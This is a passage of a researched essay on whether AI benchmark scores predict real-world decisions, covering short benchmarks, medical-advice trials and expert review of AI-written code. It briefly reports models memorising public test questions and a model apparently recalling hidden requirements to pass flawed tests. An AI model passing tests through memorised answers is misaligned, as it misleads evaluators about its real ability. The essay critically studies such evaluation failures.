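The question above provides information of 1 for a model with an ability of 0, 0.42 for a model at 1 and 0.07 for a model at 2. A question that a strong model almost always gets right is of little use for measuring how strong it is. Kipnis and colleagues therefore divided the range of abilities into bands and chose the most informative question for each band. The resulting 858 questions reproduced scores on the six benchmarks with a typical error of 1.24 points, and the overall average with an error of 0.58 points.

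These errors describe models from 2024 and earlier, but an experiment in *metabench* still illustrates how easily models can memorize a few hundred public questions. Kipnis and colleagues trained three small Llama models on one version of the short test. Scores on that version rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points, while scores on a second version, with different questions, rose by 3.3 points at most.

### Predicting models that are better than the old ones

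All these methods learn from earlier models, which is a problem if the new model is different. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using each to predict a new model's full score from its answers to only 50 questions. When the new models were drawn at random from the same pool as the earlier ones, choosing the questions carefully made little difference. Fifty random questions worked very well if a regression fitted to the earlier models converted the answers into a predicted full score. This reduced the error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers.

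Zhang and colleagues then built the predictions from weaker models and tested them on the strongest ones. Most methods no longer beat the simple average. The regression had learned which questions weak models get right together, and this pattern predicted the strongest models' performance poorly. A method that corrected its predictions using the new model's actual answers still beat the average, but usually only slightly.

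Maia Polo and colleagues had found that their short tests also worked on the newest models in their data. This is probably because newer models on a public leaderboard aren't always much better or very different, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose the best models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's result for new releases is more encouraging, though they had the advantage of five complete benchmark scores for each model instead of 50 answers.

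The simple average has the advantage that its accuracy doesn't depend on what earlier models were like, but chance can throw it off. If a model would get 80% of the whole benchmark right, its score on 50 random questions has a standard error of about 5.7 points, and halving that error takes 200 questions. When testing an unfamiliar system, asking more questions is often better than using a more sophisticated formula.

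### What the predictions are about

In *tinyBenchmarks*, a model's "true accuracy" is its score on all of MMLU. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) divides the field into two problems: estimating a benchmark score from a few questions, and filling in missing scores in a table of models and tasks. Both problems involve predicting benchmark scores. None of this work tests whether those scores predict performance on decisions that matter (criterion validity). Researchers who studied people using chatbots for medical advice, discussed in the next section, found that exam-style scores did not predict how well those people did.

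A short version of an exam that closely reproduces the full exam's results is cheaper to run, but it can't be much better evidence of competence to decide. Suppose the short version has a correlation of 0.99 with the full exam, and the full exam has a correlation of 0.3 with the quality of decisions about amputations. The short version's correlation with the quality of those decisions must then be between 0.16 and 0.43.

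Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a predictable benchmark may still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data.

### Separating capability from size and error

Scores could also rise together because bigger models are better at most things, in which case the general factor might largely measure model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, tests this idea using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. The scores come from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025.

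Kearns combines two older approaches. Factor analysis, which psychologists use, allows for errors peculiar to each test but ignores the size of a model. Scaling laws, which computer scientists use, predict performance from size, but the version in the comparison treats all the variation in scores as capability and leaves no room for measurement error. The combined model has two steps:

capability = *w* × log(size) + remainder

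adjusted score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *w* is how strongly a capability grows with size. The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in capability. A loading is how much a task depends on a capability. The error is specific to one task, so if some models score lower because of that task's answer format, this should not lower the estimate of their general ability to reason. The adjustment to the scores accounts for guessing and for scores flattening out near 100%.

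Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most for simple counting and parsing, the second for sarcasm and everyday causal judgement, and the third for problems with many steps.

Two results cast doubt on Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is a proxy for size. A version of the analysis with adjusted scores but no information about size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the adjustment, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models of equal size still tend to be good or bad at many tasks at once.

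In the thesis, Kearns also tested whether the capabilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. He fitted the prediction to the bottom 80% of scores on that task and tested it on the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the combined model, 1.473 for the older scaling method and 3.561 for size alone. The combined model predicted best on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its lead over the older method was not statistically significant, and roughly 70% of that lead came from one task about the order of events.

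So the method can clean up a set of scores, but it can only find capabilities that the questions exercise.

### Rating what each task demands

An average score also hides which cases a system can handle. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, instead rates each question by what it requires. The project's collection, ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that each question is rated on 18 scales of demands such as reasoning and knowledge. Ratings run from 0, for a negligible demand, to above 5, for a demand beyond the highest level the scale describes.

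Suppose a question about foot ulcers needs medical knowledge at level 4 and reasoning at level 2. A system that usually succeeds up to level 5 in knowledge and level 3 in reasoning should probably get it right. One that reaches level 5 in reasoning but only level 2 in knowledge probably won't, even if the two systems have the same average score. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor, called an assessor, to estimate the chance of success on each question from such ratings. They report that it predicts well even on tasks and benchmarks they did not use to build it.

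A written scale can rate the difficulty of a question that no model has seen, whereas item response theory first needs many models to answer it. A hospital could in principle rate its own cases and learn which are likely to be too hard for a system. That would be closer to the functional standard, which also concerns a particular decision.

However, the evidence still consists of questions with known answers. A rater working from the written case may not realize that the hardest part is asking about something the notes omit. A system may also be able to ask but seldom do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* builds on the same ratings to measure propensities, or what a system tends to do. These matter at least as much as capabilities once nobody is prompting the system to be careful.

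### Ranking models and certifying one

Imagine that someone has done the missing study and found a correlation of 0.9 between a short test and expert scores for real decisions. This would be an excellent result. Measure both scores in standard deviations from the average, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution. The prediction for a model is then 0.9 times its test score, and actual scores spread around the prediction with a standard deviation of

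√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44.

Suppose a model's predicted score is half a standard deviation above the pass line. Prediction errors have a standard deviation about 0.44 times as large, so the line is about 1.15 of these smaller standard deviations below the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, the model's actual score falls below the line about 12.6% of the time, so roughly one such model in eight is unfit to decide. The table gives this chance for other correlations and distances.

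| Predicted distance above the pass line | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 36% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 24% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

If trusting an unfit system is 20 times as bad as refusing a fit one, a user needs to be 95% certain that a system is fit before trusting it. When the short test has a correlation of 0.9 with the performance it is used to predict, the system's predicted score must be at least 0.73 standard deviations above the pass line for fitness to give that certainty.

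The same test would rank models very well. If two models score one standard deviation apart, the higher scorer makes better decisions in about 93% of cases. A developer could reasonably rely on the test to compare two versions of a model, as could a hospital drawing up a shortlist.

Certifying that a model meets the standard also requires knowing where the pass line is, which a correlation can't show. If every system lost two standard deviations on real decisions because none of them asked for missing information, the correlation would still be 0.9 and the ranking would be the same, but systems that would otherwise have passed comfortably would fail. Detecting that drop would require expert judgements of actual decisions.

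### Top models and related models

Including some very weak models in a study raises the correlation between test scores and other performance. The correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.65 among the top tenth of models by test score. The predictions are just as accurate for this group, but the differences between its models are much smaller.

A study of many related models also provides weaker evidence than a study of the same number of unrelated ones. Kipnis and colleagues admit that in the extreme case their analysis is like testing "several batches of clones". When they kept only each contributor's latest model, the spread of scores barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but different contributors may have started from the same base model.

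If 100 independent models show a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. If the 100 are ten families of ten identical models, there are only ten data points, and the interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98. Real models in the same family are similar but not identical, so the width of the actual interval is somewhere between these two.

Model families can also make a short test seem more predictive than it is. A developer might train all its models both to answer exam questions and to ask for missing information. In a study dominated by that family, exam scores would seem to predict the second skill well, but the prediction could fail for a developer that trained only for the exam. For one of their benchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues guarded against this by never using the same organization's models both to build the short test and to check it. The average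 error was still about two points, though they had only 30 models. Anyone checking a short test against expert judgements should divide the models in the same way, because the next system a hospital considers may come from a developer that wasn't in the study.

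## Randomized trials of AI advice to human users

Randomized trials directly measure what happens when people ask a model for help, which benchmark scores don't measure even when they predict other benchmark scores. Researchers randomly choose which participants get an AI system, then compare their decisions with those of the other participants. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the system and not from the kind of people who choose to use one.

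### The Oxford trial

The trial most directly relevant to short tests comes from the University of Oxford. Its first author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

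Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers pooled their lists. An action counted as correct if it matched the first three doctors' choice, and a list of conditions did if it included at least one condition from the pooled list.

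The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to each model and collected another 600 responses from each.

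| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People given a model chose the right action about as often as the control group did. They were less likely to name a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if a third of the people with a model named one, nearly half of the control group did. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

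### Naming the condition and choosing the action

Besides the fall from 95% to 34%, the table shows a large gap between its two columns that exists before any user takes part. Without users, the models named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the right action only a little more than half the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. A hospital that picked a model by its diagnoses would have picked Llama 3, which was the best of the three at naming conditions but the worst at choosing what to do.

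Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model could list several conditions and needed only one match, but it had a single chance to choose the action. Sending someone to the emergency department when the doctors preferred an ambulance was scored the same as telling them to stay at home, so not all of the 44% of answers marked wrong were dangerous. Still, the action is what the person has to decide, and knowing that a headache may be a bleed around the brain doesn't help someone who goes to bed anyway.

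Adding a person lowered the accuracy of diagnoses by about 60 percentage points but the accuracy of actions by only about 12. The models alone were already wrong about the action 44% of the time, compared with about 56% for people using a model.

### Where the information was lost

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. All three had done far better when given the full text, so the participants' messages left out some of the necessary information. Many participants who received a correct suggestion left it out of their final answer.

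The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

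Two participants given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. However, only the person who got the emergency advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o was right to give that fact weight, but it should have asked the other person how the headache started before reassuring them. An exam score could not have exposed this mistake, because a written exam question would have included the onset.

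The models also made it hard for users to recognise good advice. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

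The researchers then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the matching questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model. The models usually reached 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' accuracy. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users' accuracy was below 20%.

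This is a direct but rough check of criterion validity. The set had only six questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so a single answer could change a score by 10 to 17 percentage points. This noise could hide a moderate correlation. The check also mostly compares topics rather than models. It shows that a model's exam score on gallstones is a poor guide to how well its users will handle gallstones. The trial included only three models, whose users did about equally well, so it can't show whether exam scores would correctly rank a larger group of models.

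Developers could also replace the human participants with a second language model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, describe its symptoms in ordinary language and consult one of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, so a developer who relied on them would have expected much better results than real people achieved.

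The simulated patients also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. For GPT-4o, the regression coefficient linking simulated to real accuracy on actions was 0.33, with a margin of 0.25, so real users were right about 33 percentage points more often in a scenario where every simulated patient succeeded than in one where every simulated patient failed. The simulations can therefore help somewhat in finding difficult scenarios. The coefficients for the other two models were lower and no more certain, and simulated accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to real accuracy.

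A simulated patient probably does better than a real person would because it is given the whole case description and was trained on medical text. Instructing it to ignore its medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned about which symptoms matter. A real person may not mention that a headache came on suddenly because that detail doesn't seem important to them.

### Trials with newer systems

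The participants used models from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using those models will do better too.

Google researchers have reported more encouraging results with people who were actually ill. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a system that discussed their symptoms. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either a doctor's standard questions or questions the system chose itself. These four were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-guided version. A result counted as accurate if the system's top five diagnoses included the one the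 participant later reported from a clinician. The two types of questioning worked about equally well.

This suggests that developers can prevent much of the loss at the start of a conversation by making the system ask questions. The system's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations but couldn't ask their own questions. But every participant had an AI system, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none. Only 1,228 people reported a clinician's diagnosis. The researchers scored diagnoses, not what people did next, so they didn't test the choice of action, where the Oxford models were weakest. The user-guided version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model.

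*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but has no human users. The researchers took an earlier study's cases about how urgently a patient needs care and had a language model rewrite them as patients' messages, without adding or removing facts. They attribute part of the measured failure to the format of the test. But real patients leave facts out, and the study didn't test how the newer models cope with that.

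Doctors may make better use of advice than the public does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw the answers and sources of an AI system called CORA, and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but also replaced 23 of their 521 right answers with wrong ones. The study had no randomized control group, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about each question twice. The doctors also received complete questions, so no one had to draw out the facts.

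### Dividing up the fall in accuracy

To improve on the Oxford results, a developer would need to know which part of the process to fix. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the trial by changing one factor at a time, starting from the models' accuracy at naming a relevant medical condition.

| Situation | Accuracy | Fall in points |
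|---|---|---|
| The model reads the doctors' full description | 95% | |
| The model reads one message written by a participant | 83% | 12 |
| The model and the participant have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

Relying on the 95% figure means assuming that real users write like doctors and put everything in one message. Raman and colleagues call these "task assumptions" and link them to the falls of 12 and 19 points. Researchers can check both by comparing the test material with records of real conversations, and they can build a benchmark that avoids them. The remaining 30 points depend on an "outcome assumption", that the user will adopt the model's answer. Researchers have to watch what people do to check this, so Raman and colleagues conclude that even an excellent benchmark could have closed only about half of the gap.

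The size of each step depends on the order in which the researchers made the changes. Suppose they had first tried a conversation in which the user passed on the doctors' wording, and the models had been right, say, 92% of the time. Conversation would then account for only 3 of the 31 points, and the switch to participants' own wording for 28. The table therefore doesn't show that conversation does more harm than incomplete messages. The two probably make each other worse, since a long conversation matters less if the first message contains everything. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a cause as clearly important only if its share is large in several different orders.

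Some of the final 30-point fall comes from models offering right and wrong answers together without making clear which to believe, rather than from bad decisions by users. Suppose a model suggests three conditions, one of them correct, and the user writes down one of the three. The model gets full credit for the conversation, but a user who can't tell which suggestion is correct will fail two times out of three. The Oxford users' lists were slightly more accurate, item by item, than the models' suggestions.

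### Documenting a benchmark and testing in stages

Raman and colleagues propose that the designers of every medical benchmark publish a "BenchmarkCard", a short form listing the benchmark's assumptions. A hospital would then mark which assumptions hold on its own wards. The table below shows Raman and colleagues' main questions, with answers for the Oxford test of the models alone and for people who consult a chatbot at home. The last column applies the same questions to a system that interviews patients and decides for them.

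| Question | Oxford test of the models alone | Chatbot at home | System that interviews and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the case? | Experienced doctors | The patient | The patient |
| Is the information complete? | Yes | Often not | Only if the system asks |
| Is there a conversation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who makes the decision? | The model | The patient | The system |
| What matters in the end? | Correct answers | What the patient does | What happens to the patient |

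They also describe a staged evaluation, modelled on the phases of drug trials. A hospital starts with the benchmark score and the card, then collects a small sample of real conversations and measures how much accuracy falls. If the fall is large, the developer improves the system and the hospital measures again. The hospital considers the outcome assumptions only after this, ranking them by importance and looking for existing evidence. It then runs a behavioural study or a randomized trial to test the important ones that nobody has tested. For example, if patients nearly always follow the system's advice, the hospital can judge the advice without tracking every patient.

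The obvious objection is cost, but Raman and colleagues reply that the early stages need only a few samples and show whether an expensive trial is necessary. They acknowledge that they have analysed only one trial this way and that nobody has tested whether the cards improve decisions. Another weakness is that their procedure ends when performance in use is close to performance on the benchmark, and they say practitioners can then safely deploy the system. A small gap is not enough to make a system safe. If every user had followed the Oxford models' advice exactly, the gap for choosing an action would have vanished, but 44% of the choices would still have been wrong.

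### Advice to health workers in Nigeria

User approval is another easy substitute for measuring decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this substitute at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the initial and final plans without being told which was which. The physician read the two plans in random order once the researchers had fixed a software error that affected the earliest patients.

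The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed the prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But the physicians saw almost no benefit. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out a necessary drug less often, by 2.5 percentage points, but included more useless tests.

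Despite the favourable opinions, laboratory results showed that the advice did not improve testing decisions overall. After the advice, the health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, and only one (3.7%) came back positive, compared with about 11% when the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms much more broadly. Of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia, the health workers had planned to test four before the advice and five after it. The advice did improve malaria testing by reducing unnecessary tests.

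The result also depended on whether the judges had examined the patients. Academic physicians who reviewed the written records of 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors fell by about 16 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a much smaller and statistically uncertain improvement. Abaluck and colleagues attribute much of the difference to patients with high blood pressure, whose treatment the academics valued more. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the treating physicians may have known which patients would keep taking the pills. The treating physicians also made mistakes, since they had ordered tests for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia.

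The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, so their review did little to separate good advice from bad.

### Novices in a laboratory

A trial outside medicine found a similar gap between models' test scores and their practical benefit, though with much less certainty. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models, which the researchers had chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. Four of the 77 people with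 models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have seriously hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong answers or get the best answers the models could give. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial is evidence against assuming that high scores bring a large practical benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

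### A system that decides alone

All these trials measure a person and a system together, so they may understate what the system could do by itself. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) supports this objection. Fifty physicians worked on diagnostic cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

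If users given an AI system do no better than a control group, access to it didn't help them, but that doesn't prove the system unfit to decide on its own. A hospital that intends to let the system decide shouldn't treat the 34% scored by users in the Oxford trial as a forecast of the system's own accuracy.

The 95% would also be a bad forecast for a system that decides alone. Such a system still has to get the facts, and in the Oxford test of the models alone, doctors had already collected them and written them down. Removing the user's final decision restores only the last 30 points lost in Raman and colleagues' table. If patients describe their own symptoms, the best estimate for those models is the 64% they achieved in conversation. The Fitbit trial suggests that a system that interviews patients well might do considerably better.

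Better notes may not be enough, however. Abaluck and colleagues repeated the model's review of each plan using the physician's more expert observations instead of the health worker's. The advice on laboratory tests improved somewhat, but the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. This analysis assessed the model's recommendations directly, without a health worker judging which to follow.

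The models scored 56.3% on choosing the action without users, so user error can't explain that score. Users also sometimes correct a system's mistakes. One Oxford participant with the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. A system that decides alone would not have that protection, so a trial with users can also overstate how well it would do.

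Researchers could test such a system safely by adapting the arrangement in Kano. The system would interview each patient and record its decision, and a doctor would then examine and treat the patient without seeing that decision. Experts could afterwards compare the system's decision with the doctor's, as the Ontario researchers compared Mini-Mental scores with expert judgements of capacity. Simulated hospital encounters are a cheaper first step, but a simulated patient may volunteer a fact that a real patient would leave out.

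## Complete tasks judged by experts

A whole-task test gives a system a complete piece of work. The system must gather the information itself, rather than receive facts an exam writer has selected, and judge when to stop or ask. Experts judge the result, or researchers compare it with what experts did. Unlike in the Oxford trial, no human user comes between the system and the outcome.

### Having to ask for the facts

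*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind in medicine. It used the hospital records of 2,400 people who had come to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). The model first read the history of the patient's illness. It could then request a physical examination, laboratory tests or scans, and a program supplied the results from the record. This continued until the model gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In a second version, the model received all the information at the start.

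| Correct diagnoses | All information supplied | Model had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Each model scored between 11 and 13 percentage points lower when it had to request the information it needed, partly because the models stopped requesting it too early. WizardLM did not request a physical examination for 36% of the patients, although the guidelines for all four conditions call for one. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis. The models also misinterpreted the information they received. When Llama 2 Chat was given a laboratory result with its normal range, it identified only 26.5% of the low results as low.

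Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full information, and the models did 16 to 25 points worse. The doctors didn't have to request the information themselves, so the study can't show whether doing so would have made them less accurate too.

These models date from 2023, and data-use rules prevented Hager and colleagues from testing GPT-4. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a later review, notes that newer models have become better at listing possible diagnoses. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but they still show a clear false pass, because Llama 2 and two medical models built on it had matched or beaten ChatGPT on licensing-exam questions and yet were plainly unfit to diagnose these patients alone. The study's design is also still useful, because running the same cases with and without the facts supplied measures how much accuracy a system loses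 when it has to find them.

### A full psychiatric consultation

*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more of a doctor's work, using simulated patients built from 1,193 psychiatric records. A system had to interview the patient, request examinations, write a clinical note, make a diagnosis and plan the treatment. The simulated patient recalled only what was relevant to the current topic, so it was less likely to volunteer a fact that a real patient would leave out. Twelve models took part, along with eight experts (five psychiatrists and three psychology specialists) and 14 medical trainees.

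The table gives scores out of 100 for the people, for Baichuan-M2, which was the strongest of the specialised medical models, and for GPT-5.5.

| | Experts | Trainees | Baichuan-M2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found in the interview | 82 | 78 | 51 | 69 |
| Examinations requested | 92 | 71 | 25 | 23 |
| Facts recorded in the note | 89 | 83 | 51 | 45 |
| Category of disorder | 91 | 81 | 81 | 70 |
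| Specific disorder | 83 | 73 | 43 | 50 |
| Average | 87 | 77 | 50 | 52 |

Yang and colleagues report an average gap of 37.28 points between the experts and Baichuan-M2. In their abstract, they present this as the gap for the strongest model, but by their own figures GPT-5.5 did slightly better, with a gap of about 36 points.

A large part of the gap comes from the examination score, which is the share of examinations in the real record that the system also requested. It deducts nothing for useless requests, so a doctor who ordered every examination would score 100. The score therefore partly measures agreement with the habits of the hospitals that supplied the records. Without the examination row, Baichuan-M2 still trails the experts by about 30 points. Both models were also much better at identifying the category of disorder than the specific disorder, which treatment often depends on.

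Some of the missing facts were ones a patient is unlikely to volunteer. In the interviews, GPT-5.5 found 85% of the facts about the patient's main complaint but only 56% of those about the patient's mental state, such as signs of disturbed thinking or perception.

The models did better on five quality ratings, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The top-scoring model beat the experts on expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). A different model scored highest on each of these three. The experts stayed ahead on professional interviewing and, narrowly, on the quality of their notes.

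High ratings didn't guarantee accurate diagnosis. MedGemma-4B was rated the most empathetic model but scored 3 out of 100 for identifying the specific disorder. QwQ-32B was rated the most rigorous and beat the experts on all three of these ratings, but scored only 26 on identification, compared with the experts' 83. Well-organised reasoning therefore seems to earn a high rating for rigour even when it leads to the wrong diagnosis.

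Clinicians didn't give these ratings either. Yang and colleagues trained five small language models to imitate clinicians' ratings, and report agreement of 0.944 on a version of the kappa scale. But they kept only test samples on which three experts had all agreed, which removed the doubtful cases. The models also learned from consultations conducted by language models, so they may misjudge the brisker manner of a human doctor.

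The two kinds of score diverge widely in one of the paper's examples. A patient mentions anxiety and strange sounds. GPT-5.5 asks whether the sounds resemble whispering in the ear or come from outside. Qwen3-14B says how frightening this must be and invites the patient to say more. GPT-5.5 recovered 90% of the relevant facts and Qwen3-14B recovered 7.5%, but the automatic rater gave GPT-5.5 the lowest possible mark for empathy and Qwen3-14B a 4.

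### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good field for checking automatic scores against expert judgment, because a program and an expert can judge the same work. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the human programmers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have added to their code without further work.

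Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, while the original programmers spent an average of 1.3 hours on a task. Both projects are large and have unusually high standards, so a small company might have accepted some of this code.

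Zero acceptances out of four is also weak evidence. If the true acceptance rate for code that passes the tests were 53%, all four would still be rejected about one time in 20.

A larger follow-up by METR (2026) indeed found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark, which developers have widely used to compare models, is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. A solution passes if it satisfies the project's tests. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches from five models released in 2024 and 2025, without being told who or what had written each patch. The estimate of about half includes an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

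Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem at all. The maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, so they applied a somewhat lower standard than usual.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. This is a fair defence of a programming assistant, but a weaker one of a system that decides alone about a patient, because no reviewer returns its decision for revision.

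### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic scoring can also mark good work as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

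The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, programmers must make a diagram tool display certain information about the code. The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests cover all three, but the problem description includes only one.

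The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. If the other 362 problems are all sound, about 16% of the benchmark is flawed, and a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

A model that remembers the original solution can satisfy unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced that parameter. The same flawed test can therefore wrongly fail a capable system and wrongly pass one that has seen the answer.

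In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while many of the failed patches that the maintainers reviewed were wrong.

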